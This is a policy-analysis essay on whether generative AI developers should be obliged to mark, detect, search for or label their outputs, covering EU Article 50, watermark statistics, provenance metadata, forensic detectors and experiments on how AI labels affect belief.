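# Should AI developers be responsible for detecting their own outputs?

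## Marking, detecting and labelling: four duties a firm could have

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Legislators and researchers have debated for several years whether the developers of these systems should have to make their outputs recognisable. In 2023 several large AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar techniques (Srinivasan, *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Brookings Institution, 2024). Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark the content their systems generate and to make it detectable. California and China have adopted their own rules.

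In much of the debate, the claim that AI companies should be "responsible for detection" covers four separate obligations. A company could be required to put a machine-readable mark in everything its system makes, give other people a tool that recognises those outputs, search for them online, or ensure that a visible notice accompanies them wherever people encounter them. The obligations differ in cost and in who can carry them out. Following a single image makes these differences easier to see.

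### One image and five parties

Suppose a company trains an image model and licenses it to a smaller company, which sells a design app under its own brand. Someone uses the app to make a realistic picture of a flooded railway station in a city where there has been no flood. She crops it, adds a caption and posts it on a social network, where a stranger scrolls past it.

The model builder knows how the model works. If the model runs on the builder's own servers, the builder also receives each request and sends back each picture. It can add a hidden pattern to the picture, keep the key that a detector needs, and store a copy. It usually does not know who the app's customer is or what she wants the picture for, and it has no control over the picture once the app receives it.

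The app company knows the customer's account, her request and any edits she makes inside the app. It also decides what kind of file she downloads, which affects whether the file keeps information the model builder attached. Under EU law, the app company has the main obligation, rather than the model builder. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, define a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The app company may rely on the model builder's mark, but must be able to show that the mark is good enough. Article 50 does not explicitly cover a model that its builder only licenses to others, although the Commission encourages builders to add marking at the model level. The "generating firm", meaning the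 company whose AI system produced the content, is therefore the app company here. It would be the model builder if the customer had used the builder's own chatbot.

The user knows that the picture is synthetic, what she asked for, what she changed and why she is posting it. Her legal position depends on whether she is acting professionally or privately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that uses a system it built is both provider and deployer. If she works for an advertising agency, the agency is the deployer and must disclose that a realistic fake is artificial. If she posts the picture as a private person, the European Commission reads the Act as placing no such obligation on her, even for deepfakes on social media. The app company must mark the picture in either case.

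The platform, in this case the social network, receives a file and an account name but never sees the request. It can learn that the picture is synthetic if a mark it can read has survived, if the user ticks a box when uploading, or if its own analysis suggests so. It controls how many people see the picture, whether a notice appears beside it, and whether the copy it serves keeps the original file's metadata. The viewer has only the picture and whatever the platform displays with it. She can run the picture through a detector if she is suspicious and knows which one to try.

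So only the companies at the start of the chain, and a user who may have reasons to keep quiet, reliably know where the picture came from, but the platform near the end controls what the audience sees. A mark is meant to pass that knowledge along to the platform.

### Ways to recognise an output

A watermark is a mark in the pixels, sound or word choices themselves, which a matching detector can find. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random from several plausible candidates. A watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the preceding words to decide which candidates to favour at each step. Srinivasan compares this to loading dice. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens.

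In a simplified case, the key favours half of the vocabulary at each step, so a human writer uses favoured words about 50% of the time. The probability that at least 130 words out of 200 would be favoured by chance is about one in 75,000. For at least 33 words out of 50, which is almost the same proportion, it is about one in 60. Detection therefore depends heavily on the length of the text, and also on how freely the model can choose its words. A model has many chances to pick favoured words when writing a children's story, but none when reciting the Declaration of Independence, because the wording is fixed.

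Images offer more room to hide a watermark. Many image models start from random static and refine it step by step into a picture. In the "tree-ring" method, from researchers at the University of Maryland, the model starts from static that contains a hidden pattern. The detector runs the process backwards to recover the static and looks for the pattern. Other schemes add a pattern to the finished picture. Each detector looks for one particular pattern, so a company's watermark normally gives it a provider-specific detector, one that recognises only the outputs of its own systems.

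Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The most widespread format is C2PA, an industry standard. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued the metadata and whether it has changed since. Metadata can hold much more detail than a watermark. For example, a sample result for an image in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* gives the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second. But metadata is stored alongside the content, so saving the picture in another way may remove it.

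A company can also log its system's outputs. It stores either the outputs or their fingerprints, which are condensed descriptions that still match after moderate changes to the content, and compares any queried item with the store. Logging does not alter the output, but the company then holds a record of everything its customers have made, perhaps indefinitely. Srinivasan treats this loss of privacy as the central objection.

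Forensic detection uses traces in unmarked content to judge whether AI made it. InfoQ (2026) describes a Google service of this kind, which analyses pixel-level artefacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies in an uploaded image. The method needs no cooperation from the generating firm and can in principle catch content from any source. But it infers origin from resemblance, so its false positive rate (the share of content not made by the system that the detector wrongly attributes to it) matters more than it would for a signed record. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, was drafted by experts who did not consider forensic detection mature enough to satisfy the Act.

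Companies combine these techniques because their weaknesses differ. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to its images and also embeds SynthID, a watermark that Google developed. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added watermarks to supported audio in July 2026 and announced in October that it was extending the work to text in the EU.

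All of these techniques are for machines, whereas a label is a notice of AI origin that people can see or hear, such as an "AI" icon in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) likewise distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal that makes the artificial origin detectable, from labelling, which tells an individual about it. The picture of the station can contain an intact watermark and still reach its viewer without a label, and a newspaper can print "made with AI" under a picture that contains no mark. A platform that reads marks can turn them into labels, but it has to choose to do so.

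### The four duties

A duty to mark requires a firm to put a machine-readable mark in every output. The firm adds the mark when the system generates the content, and does not need to know where the content will go.

A duty to supply a detector requires a firm to give others a tool for checking whether an item is one of its outputs. This duty lasts longer than the duty to mark, because pictures keep circulating after a product has closed. Signatories of the European Commission's code who withdraw their own detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities.

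A duty to search would require a firm to look for its outputs wherever they have spread, without being asked. The firm would need access to social networks, websites and perhaps private groups, and would have to run its detector over a mass of material, most of it from other people.

A duty to label where found would require a firm to ensure that its outputs carry a label wherever people encounter them. The firm does not run most of the places where this happens. It could build a visible label into the content, though someone could crop it out, or it could persuade platforms to display one.

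Each duty can exist without the next. A firm could watermark every image but keep the key to itself, so that nobody outside the firm could benefit. The European Commission treats marking and detection as distinct elements of Article 50, so marking alone does not comply. A firm can also supply a detector without ever searching for its outputs. For example, OpenAI has a verification page where people can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to be checked for signals from its own tools, but it need not check anything that nobody submits.

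A firm could also search for its outputs without labelling them. It might instead count them, report them to the police or ask for their removal. Content moderation by platforms is a partial parallel. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines the database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Of about 153 million statements filed under "synthetic media", 98% concerned action taken on the platform's own initiative. About 130 million reported removal, and only 1.4 million reported a label. These are counts of statements rather than separate items, and they do not establish that a platform acted *because* the content was synthetic. They are still consistent with the view that finding content and labelling it are separate activities.

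A firm can also supply a detector that relies on its logs, without marking any outputs. A platform can label a picture as AI-generated because the uploader declared it, without anyone running a detector.

Writers on the subject use "responsible" for all of these duties, so two people who agree that AI firms should be responsible for detection can want quite different laws. The OECD's *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* presents the position of a group at the Global Partnership on AI, an international policy body. The group wants firms whose systems generate content to be "legally responsible for reliable content detection", meaning they must demonstrate a working detector before releasing a system. This is a duty to supply a detector. The group also wants the law to make social media companies scan systematically for AI content, which is a duty to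 search. The European Commission's code refers to a signatory's responsibility for ensuring that its outputs carry suitable marks. Sekwenz describes labelling as a practice that distributes responsibility among AI providers, deployers, platforms, uploaders and recipients.

### A task in advance and liability afterwards

"Responsible" has a second ambiguity. It can mean that the law gives someone a task beforehand, or that someone is liable to pay for harm once it has happened. All four duties are responsibilities of the first kind, so a firm that releases unmarked images breaches a duty to mark even if none of the images causes harm.

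A shopkeeper near the station might see the picture of the flood, close for the day and lose the takings. If the app company marked the picture perfectly, it did its task, but whether it owes the shopkeeper anything is a separate question that depends on matters such as fault and causation. Without the mark, the company would have failed at its task, but the shopkeeper would have lost the same money because they never checked the picture.

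The European Commission writes that platforms which only pass on other people's AI content are neither "responsible" nor "liable" under the AI Act, though they may still have obligations or liability under the Digital Services Act and other law. It also warns that marking or labelling content does not affect whether it is illegal, so doing so is not a general defence. For example, a deepfake that infringes a copyright still does so when it is labelled.

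### Hard cases

The viewer takes a screenshot of the station picture and sends it to a friend. The new file does not contain the old metadata. A watermark may well survive, which OpenAI gives as a reason for using both metadata and watermarks. If the app company's only duty was to mark the picture, it met that duty when it marked the original, whatever the viewer did later. The European Commission's code is stricter. It requires signatories to make their marks robust, as far as is technically feasible, to ordinary handling such as taking screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. A duty to mark therefore needs a standard of durability, or a firm could satisfy it with a mark that disappears the first time anyone shares the picture. Because a screenshot can remove a mark, a picture in which the firm's detector finds nothing may be a human's work, another firm's output, or the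 firm's own output without its mark.

When a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a person from a real photograph, the European Commission would require a mark if the removal changes the picture's meaning. It would not require one for removing red-eye or dust spots. The duty therefore depends on a threshold that somebody has to apply to a great many borderline edits. Sekwenz argues that the relevant question is whether AI materially changes the communicative status of the content, and cites beauty filters and background extension as cases that "real" and "fake" don't capture.

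A detector that answers only yes or no will mislead when most of a picture is genuine. OpenAI words its positive result to cover content that was either generated by its tools or exported from them. The European Commission's labelling icons include one for partly modified content, according to the account reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). One example of its use is a photograph of an empty apartment that someone has furnished with AI.

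A 50-word message in English is roughly 65 or 70 tokens long. The European Commission's code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking because current techniques are too unreliable at that length, and plain text can't carry metadata, so a duty to mark would require almost nothing of the firm. The firm could still supply a detector that looks the message up in a log, but it would have to store its customers' correspondence. If the user puts the same message in a PDF or Word document, the file can carry signed metadata, so what the firm can be expected to do depends more on the format than on the text.

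Suppose one firm's system generates the pictures in a clip and another's generates the voice. The European Commission requires marks in both the video and the audio, so each firm has a duty to mark its own contribution. Detection is harder because each firm's detector normally finds only that firm's mark, so a negative result from one leaves the other firm's contribution unchecked. A detector may also be unable to check some types of file. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that OpenAI's tool cannot yet check video.

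Sharing a watermark would help. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as Google's partners on SynthID. Signatories of the EU code also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. A label, however, applies to the whole clip. Neither firm may have seen the finished clip, so the person who assembled it, or the platform, is better placed to add one.

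**An output of a downloaded model.** Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer does not see or log what people make with it. Srinivasan points out that even if the developer includes a watermark, a user may be able to switch it off by deleting a few lines of code. The European Commission holds that Article 50 covers open-source systems but not open-source components, which include models that are not systems in themselves. A company that builds an app on such a model becomes the provider and has to mark its outputs. A private person who runs the model at home has arguably put nothing on the market, and the disclosure rule for deployers exempts private use. Nobody may have a duty to mark that person's pictures, and a developer with a duty to search for them could rely only on forensic detection. The group at the Global Partnership on AI takes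 this as a reason to side with those who caution against open weights. Someone who values open models could instead take it as a reason to limit the duty to systems that a firm operates itself.

As obligations on a generating firm, the four duties come to the following.

| Duty | What it demands | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| To mark | A machine-readable mark in every output, from the moment of generation | An output leaves the system unmarked although a workable technique exists for that kind of content |
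| To supply a detector | A tool that recognises the firm's outputs when others ask | Outsiders have no means of checking, or the firm withdraws the tool while its outputs still circulate |
| To search | Looking for the firm's outputs wherever they have spread, without a request | The firm waits for reports and does not examine the places that the duty covers |
| To label where found | A label on the output in the place where people meet it | People meet the output with no label, even if its mark is intact and the detector works |

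## What a firm can detect in its own outputs, and what it cannot

The case for giving detection duties to the generating firm depends on the firm being able to recognise its own outputs in ways that outsiders cannot. A Global Partnership on AI group, in a position published by the OECD, argues that only the generating firm sees the prompts, so only it can report how much of an item a human contributed. The firm also holds any watermark key and any log of outputs.

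Much of the evidence on this premise comes from the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), which outside experts wrote to inform the EU's code of practice. One study covers text, one covers audio, and one covers images and video.

### Counting favoured words

The reliability of a text watermark follows from a short calculation. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, describes the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. In its simplest form it works like this (a "word" here is strictly a token):

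1. Before the model chooses a word, the software combines a secret key with the last few words of the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using four.
2. The result looks random but is repeatable. The software uses it to split the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The split changes with every new word.
3. The software raises the probability of the favoured words, and the model makes its choice. Unfavoured words stay possible, so the model can still write "the" where the sentence needs it.
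4. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the splits for a suspect text and counts the favoured words. It does not need the model.

In a text of T words that someone wrote without the key, chance gives about T/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). If the detector counts g favoured words, its score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

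Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 65%. A 200-word text then has about 130 of them, 30 more than the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 7.07, so z is about 4.2. A 50-word text has 32.5 on average, an excess of 7.5 with a standard deviation of 3.54, so z is only about 2.1. The watermark is equally strong in both texts, but the excess grows in proportion to length while the standard deviation grows with the square root of length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

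The threshold score depends on how many false accusations are acceptable. In Puccetti's example, the threshold is 4, which unmarked text would exceed about once in 30,000 times. A marked passage about a species of turtle has 72 favoured words out of 100 and scores 4.4. An unmarked passage on the same subject has 51 out of 91 and scores 1.15, and unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in eight.

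With 65% favoured words, the average score reaches 4 at about 178 words, not far from the 200-token floor in the EU code. Many texts of that length would still score below 4, because the share of favoured words varies. If each word is an independent draw, the detector would miss about four in ten marked texts of 200 words and about one in sixty of 400 words. At 50 words, it would catch only about one in sixty. The firm could lower the threshold to 2 for short texts, but a school that checked 6,000 answers of 50 words, all written by its pupils, would then wrongly flag about 100 of those answers.

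Research papers commonly allow a false positive rate of 1%, but Puccetti notes that a firm with heavy traffic may want a rate below one in a million. In the example above, that would raise the average length of text needed to about 250 words.

Some schemes do better than these figures. Google's SynthID for text uses several splits at once. In one version, the model draws eight candidate words, and three rounds each eliminate half of them, leaving one. The OECD reports detection rates of up to 95% for Google's scheme. Puccetti also cites a method that reliably detected marked texts of only 35 tokens after up to half the tokens had been randomly edited, although its performance depended heavily on how freely the model could choose its words. Most studies do not test texts shorter than 30 to 50 words, because performance drops sharply below that. Computer code is hard to mark because its syntax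 leaves few free choices, so schemes for code concentrate on places such as variable names and comments.

Editing also lowers the score. If someone replaces half of the words in the 200-word text without regard to the key, the expected share of favoured words falls from 65% to 57.5%. The score falls to 2.1, the same as for 50 untouched words. In practice the score would fall further, because each new word also changes the split for the words just after it.

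### Marks in images and sound

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's image watermark of the same name. One neural network, the encoder, adds an imperceptible pattern to the finished picture, and a matching decoder network looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The mark can also carry a short message, for instance to distinguish between models. The trained networks do much the same job as the secret key in a text watermark, so Google has to protect them from copying.

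Gowal and colleagues report that a version of SynthID available to Google's partners outperformed the other methods they tested in image quality and in surviving common changes. However, *Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made faces, cites research in which even basic alterations degraded SynthID signals. The two accounts are hard to compare because researchers have not agreed on which alterations a mark should survive. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, found no unified benchmark and little experience of attacks on marks in actual use. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, adds that nobody has comprehensively tested schemes that hide a pattern in the random noise a model starts from, such as the tree-ring method. A firm's description of its image watermark as "robust"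 therefore means little unless the firm also states the changes tested, the detection rate and the false positive rate.

The figures for audio are clearer. A system can mark a recording by hiding a string of bits in it, using changes too slight to hear. The bit error rate is the share of those bits that the detector reads wrongly. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) compares Audiowmark, which uses hand-designed rules to alter the sound's spectrum, with newer methods that use neural networks. On clean recordings, Audiowmark and the neural method AudioSeal both detect almost every mark. In one set of tests, common changes to the sound raised Audiowmark's bit error rate from about 3% to about 14%. WavMark, another neural method, had an error rate of about 0.5% under similar conditions. AudioSeal detected marks more accurately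 than WavMark in a wider range of tests.

A simple yes-or-no check for the mark can still work with a 14% error rate. Audiowmark's message has 128 bits, so about 110 would still be right, compared with 64 by chance. The formula used for text gives a score of about 8. However, 18 wrong bits could spoil a message that names the model or the time of generation, unless the scheme can correct errors. Because 14% is an average, the mark could also be missing entirely from some recordings.

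All of these figures describe ordinary handling. People who deliberately try to remove a mark can be more effective, and Serra and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which both hand-designed and neural audio marks could be removed. Puccetti recounts a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under assumptions that seemed reasonable, someone can always remove a text watermark without spoiling the text. A 2025 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that marks could in practice withstand the attack used in the proof. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

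People can also forge marks, so that a firm appears to have made something it did not. Making a mark more durable can make forgery easier. If a watermark survives changes to a few words, someone can change "the minister denied the charge" to "the minister admitted the charge", and the detector will still attribute the text to the firm. Puccetti regards this tension as inherent, since marks that resist forgery tend to be easy to remove.

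### Signatures and stored copies

Signed metadata is much harder to forge than to remove. The generating firm's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the hash and a statement of origin with a private key that only the firm holds. Any edit to the file invalidates the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the firm's public key, as long as they have a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to whom.

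A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of who signed the file, but not that the signed statement is true, because C2PA does not require anyone to verify it. Fritz also criticises C2PA for tolerating signatures whose certificates have expired or been revoked. A more common problem is that the metadata is lost, because it often exceeds 10 kilobytes and many image hosts strip large blocks of metadata to save space.

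Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* concludes that no single method can prevent deception, and even the usual pairing of metadata with a watermark can fail. If someone strips the signature from a document and alters a few sentences, the watermark may remain and wrongly attribute the new wording to the model.

A firm that logs its outputs can check a suspect text against them without having marked them. It only has to decide how similar the text must be to a logged output to count as a match. Of the five kinds of text detection Puccetti compares, he rates this one the most resistant to editing, slightly ahead of watermarks. Outsiders cannot reproduce it because they do not have the log.

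The record of outputs is also the main difficulty. Puccetti considers a complete store of text incompatible with users' right to erasure under EU data protection law. Size is another problem. Music recognition services can search up to a billion songs, but Serra and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of synthetic recordings and think a search on that scale would be impractical. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether engineers might eventually make it practical. For some purposes, storing the genuine material makes more sense. If a parliament fingerprinted official recordings of all its debates, a clip of a supposed debate that matched none of them would deserve suspicion.

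Stored prompts are also limited evidence of what a human contributed. If a user pasted in three paragraphs and asked for a fourth, the firm can see that she supplied the three, but not whether she wrote them herself, took them from a colleague or generated them with another company's model.

### Why a public detector can weaken a mark

A firm is better placed than others to read its own watermark mostly because it holds the secret key. Anyone with the key to the text watermark above could run the count equally well. The firm could in principle publish the key, but anyone who knows which words the key favours can also avoid them or use them to forge the mark.

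A firm can instead keep the key secret and answer queries on a website. This protects the key better, but it lets people trying to evade detection check whether they have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one defence, and in October 2025 Google offered its SynthID-Image verification service only to trusted testers. *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy* (Xing, Shi and colleagues, 2024) identified companies' reluctance to share technical details as an obstacle to detecting watermarks.

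Researchers have tried to design marks that anyone can read but only the firm can write. Puccetti describes text watermarks of this kind, one of which hides a cryptographic signature in the choice of words. These watermarks survive editing less well than marks with a secret key. Serra and colleagues think a similar design would reduce some of the risk for audio.

Fritz considers a compromise that gives access to platforms and, on request, to law enforcement, but not to the general public. He notes that this would reduce openness and outside scrutiny, and he prefers schemes that remain secure when everyone knows how they work. A duty to supply a detector therefore has to specify who gets access and how much. Wider access helps more viewers, but it also gives more help to people trying to defeat the mark. Signed metadata avoids this problem because the public key cannot be used to forge a signature.

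### What a hit and a miss are worth

Even a good detector can mislead its users if most of what it examines came from elsewhere. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images. The firm's system made 20,000 of them, other AI systems made 180,000, and the other 800,000 are not synthetic. The firm's detector finds 90% of the firm's own images. The table compares a false positive rate of 0.1%, at which Gowal and colleagues calibrated their image detectors, with a rate of 1%, which is usual in research on text.

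| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's images found | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Other images wrongly attributed to the firm | 980 | 9,800 |
| Share of hits that are right | 95% | 65% |
| Images cleared | 981,020 | 972,200 |
| Synthetic images among those cleared | 181,820 | 180,200 |
| Share of cleared images that are synthetic | 18.5% | 18.5% |

The detector misses 10% of the firm's images in both cases, but at the higher false positive rate about one hit in three is wrong. If the firm's system had made only 2,000 of the million images, about 64% of the hits would be right even at the 0.1% rate. A small company would therefore need a lower false positive rate than a large one for its hits to be as reliable.

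The last row shows that the tool is little help in finding out whether a picture is genuine. Before the check, 20% of the images were synthetic. Among the images the detector clears, 18.5% still are, because it is designed to detect only this firm's images. The result is much more informative about whether *this* firm made the picture, since that probability falls from 2% to 0.2%.

Wider coverage would help a great deal. If ten firms had made 20,000 images each, and the platform ran all ten detectors at the 0.1% rate, only about 2.4% of the cleared images would be synthetic, assuming the detectors erred independently. But the platform would also wrongly flag about 8,000 non-synthetic images, roughly ten times as many as with one detector, because any of the ten could raise a false alarm.

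Puccetti proposes a central verifier for text that would check for signed metadata and then pass the text to each participating firm's detector. Without such a verifier, users might have to try every company's tool in turn, as Serra and colleagues warn for audio. Neither arrangement would detect the outputs of companies that do not take part, or of models that people run themselves.

### Models that anyone can run

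In the text scheme above, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and separate software then adjusts those probabilities in favour of the chosen half. Someone who runs a downloaded model can easily switch off its watermark by using software that leaves out the adjustment, because the model's parameters, or weights, work just as well without it. They can likewise leave out an encoder that marks finished images.

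Researchers have therefore tried to build the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. One approach is to train the model on watermarked text, so that it learns to favour the same words. Puccetti cites a 2024 study in which marking 5% of the training data was enough for statistically significant detection, and another in which 1% was enough. GaussMark, a newer method published by Block and colleagues in 2025, requires no training. It adds a small amount of random noise to some of the weights, and someone who knows that noise can test statistically whether a text came from the altered model. Block and colleagues found that the altered models wrote as well as the originals or better.

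Changing the software can remove an ordinary watermark, but not a mark built into the model's weights. However, Puccetti's January 2026 review of the research found that marks in weights generally need longer texts for reliable detection, and that several of the methods require access to the model to check a text. Further training can also remove these marks. It takes powerful hardware that an ordinary user may not have, but it is a standard way to adapt an open-weight model, so a company might remove the mark by accident.

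For images, a scheme called Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that produces the final picture, so that every output carries a fixed signature. Fritz notes that schemes of this type often reduce image quality and work poorly when another AI system redraws the picture.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore make its outputs somewhat easier to recognise when users leave the weights unchanged. But it cannot guarantee that outputs will carry the mark, and it has no record of outputs to check against. Puccetti does not think restricting open models is the right response, but the group at the Global Partnership on AI does.

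### Detection without a mark

For an item with no mark and no stored copy, the remaining option is forensic detection, where the generating firm has much less of an advantage. One method for text measures the probability a language model assigns to each word, since generated text tends to use more probable words than human writing does. Puccetti notes that this works best with a model similar to the one that generated the text. The generating firm has the exact model, but if the model is open-weight, everyone else has it too. The other main method is to train a classifier on many examples of human and AI content, which any company with enough data can do.

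A firm's inside knowledge of its own model does not guarantee that it can detect AI-written text reliably. OpenAI's early text classifier, from 2023, caught only 26% of the AI-written text in a demanding test set, Xing and colleagues report. They also cite research in which leading detectors often mistook the work of non-native English writers for AI text. Vanderbilt University was among the institutions that stopped using such tools, because the companies would not disclose how they identified AI text.

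Detectors have since improved, at least on familiar material. Fritz reports 80% to 99% accuracy on images and video that resemble the training data, but markedly lower accuracy on content from a generator the detector was not trained on. The OECD reports about 90% accuracy for a tool that TrueMedia developed in close cooperation with generator companies and used on political images during the 2024 US election campaign. Puccetti finds that commercial text detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram, like the research methods, do worse on paraphrased text and on kinds of writing missing from their training data. In audio, the component that turns a model's internal data into sound can leave traces that identify the system. Serra and colleagues report high accuracy in some tests, but changing the pitch or speed can erase the traces, and developers have to update the detectors as new generators appear.

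A forensic detector's wider reach changes the base-rate figures. Suppose the platform runs one on the same million images, and it correctly classifies 90% of the synthetic images and 90% of the others. Only about 2.7% of the images it clears would be synthetic, compared with 18.5% for the single firm's watermark detector. But it would also flag 80,000 images that are not synthetic, so only 69% of the images it flags would be synthetic. Fritz therefore suggests using such detectors to select suspicious items for human review, and warns against relying on them alone for a final judgement.

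## The argument that the generating firm is the right party to carry the duty

The Global Partnership on AI group called for compulsory detectors in 2023, first in a policy report and then in a journal article. The computer scientists Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi led the work, and their co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023), proposed a law under which a developer could release a generative model to the public only after demonstrating a reliable detector for its content. The detector would be free for anyone to use. The developer could choose the technique, such as a watermark, a log of outputs or a better method developed later. The duty would apply to whoever built the underlying model rather than to the many companies that build apps on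 it, because a small number of models power most of the apps.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People often need to know whether a person or a machine produced what they are looking at.
2. As generators improve, nobody will be able to detect their output reliably unless the developer builds in some support for detection.
3. Developers can afford to provide that support.
4. Some developers will not provide it voluntarily.
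5. The law should therefore require it.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that the generating firm should carry the duty. Platforms, users or camera makers might solve the same problem better or more cheaply, and if so, lawmakers should turn to them first.

The two 2023 publications defend the need to know in different ways. The policy report, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), endorses a general right to know whether content comes from a human or a machine. The article puts more weight on particular needs. A teacher wants to know how much a pupil has learned, a patient whether anyone checked the doctor's letter for errors, and a content moderator whether a post is part of a mass campaign. The article compares these needs to those behind food labelling, where shoppers have no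 universal right to know what is in their food, but their need sometimes justifies making the producer tell them. An argument from particular needs is easier to defend than a general right, but it supports a narrower duty, since nobody has a comparable need to know whether a person or a machine drew a birthday card.

### Later versions and the claim of influence

The policy report covered only models that advanced the state of the art, whereas the article covered any such model intended for public use. A year later, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, considered who should use the detectors. They would require social media companies to scan everything posted, flag AI content, and reduce the reach of accounts that post large amounts of it for advertising revenue. Search engines would have to withhold sites that carry a lot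 of AI content without clearly identifying it. They also call for a ban on releasing the weights of new frontier models, the most capable ones. For search engines, the group's later article for the OECD recommends only that regulators monitor them.

So even the proponents do not want the generating firm to carry all four duties. They would have it make detection possible and leave the searching and labelling to platforms.

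Their claims of influence have grown over time. In October 2023 they wrote that the European Parliament had made "some reference" to their proposal in its amendments to the AI Act. In 2024 they called the proposal influential, along with allied efforts, and the OECD article states that it "was incorporated" into the Act. Article 50 does require outputs to be "detectable", which is close to what they asked for. But the Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, before the policy report came out in July, so any influence on them must have come through earlier drafts or conversations. They cite no drafting record. They also note in their report that China had passed a law in 2022 requiring providers to mark generated content, so the general idea was already circulating.

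The Act also differs from the proposal. It does not make release conditional on a demonstration to regulators, and it limits the duty to what is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty falls on the provider, as Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. In the example of the flooded station, the provider is the app company, whereas Knott and his co-authors would have placed the duty on the model builder.

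### What labels do to belief

Several experiments have tested whether people are better off when told that content is synthetic. Because these experiments test visible labels, they are most relevant to a duty to label synthetic content where it is found, and less relevant to a teacher or fact-checker who uses a detector to answer a specific question.

Labels modestly reduce belief in the claims of posts with misleading AI-generated images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to the 44th. A "manipulated"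 label reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34.

The plain AI label had little effect on sharing. In the first experiment, people's stated willingness to share the post fell by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08. The "manipulated" and "false" labels reduced willingness to share. People share posts for many reasons besides believing them, and an AI label does not mean that a post is false.

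Results for text are less consistent. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made 4,976 American and British participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same effect on perceived accuracy when a representative sample of British adults read a labelled article, but the label had limited broader effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 1,601 Americans, labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones. A label may make readers trust a text less without making its arguments less convincing.

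A more serious problem is that labels also reduce belief in things that are true. Altay and Gilardi's participants gave lower ratings to labelled headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Wittenberg and colleagues could not have observed this effect, because all their posts were misleading. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US the same 24 posts, split equally among the four combinations of true or false claims with human-made or AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and another saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

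When an AI image accompanied a false claim, people correctly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people use the label as a shortcut for judging truth, though it only indicates the image's origin. Participants still liked the labels, and about 76% wanted them on real platforms.

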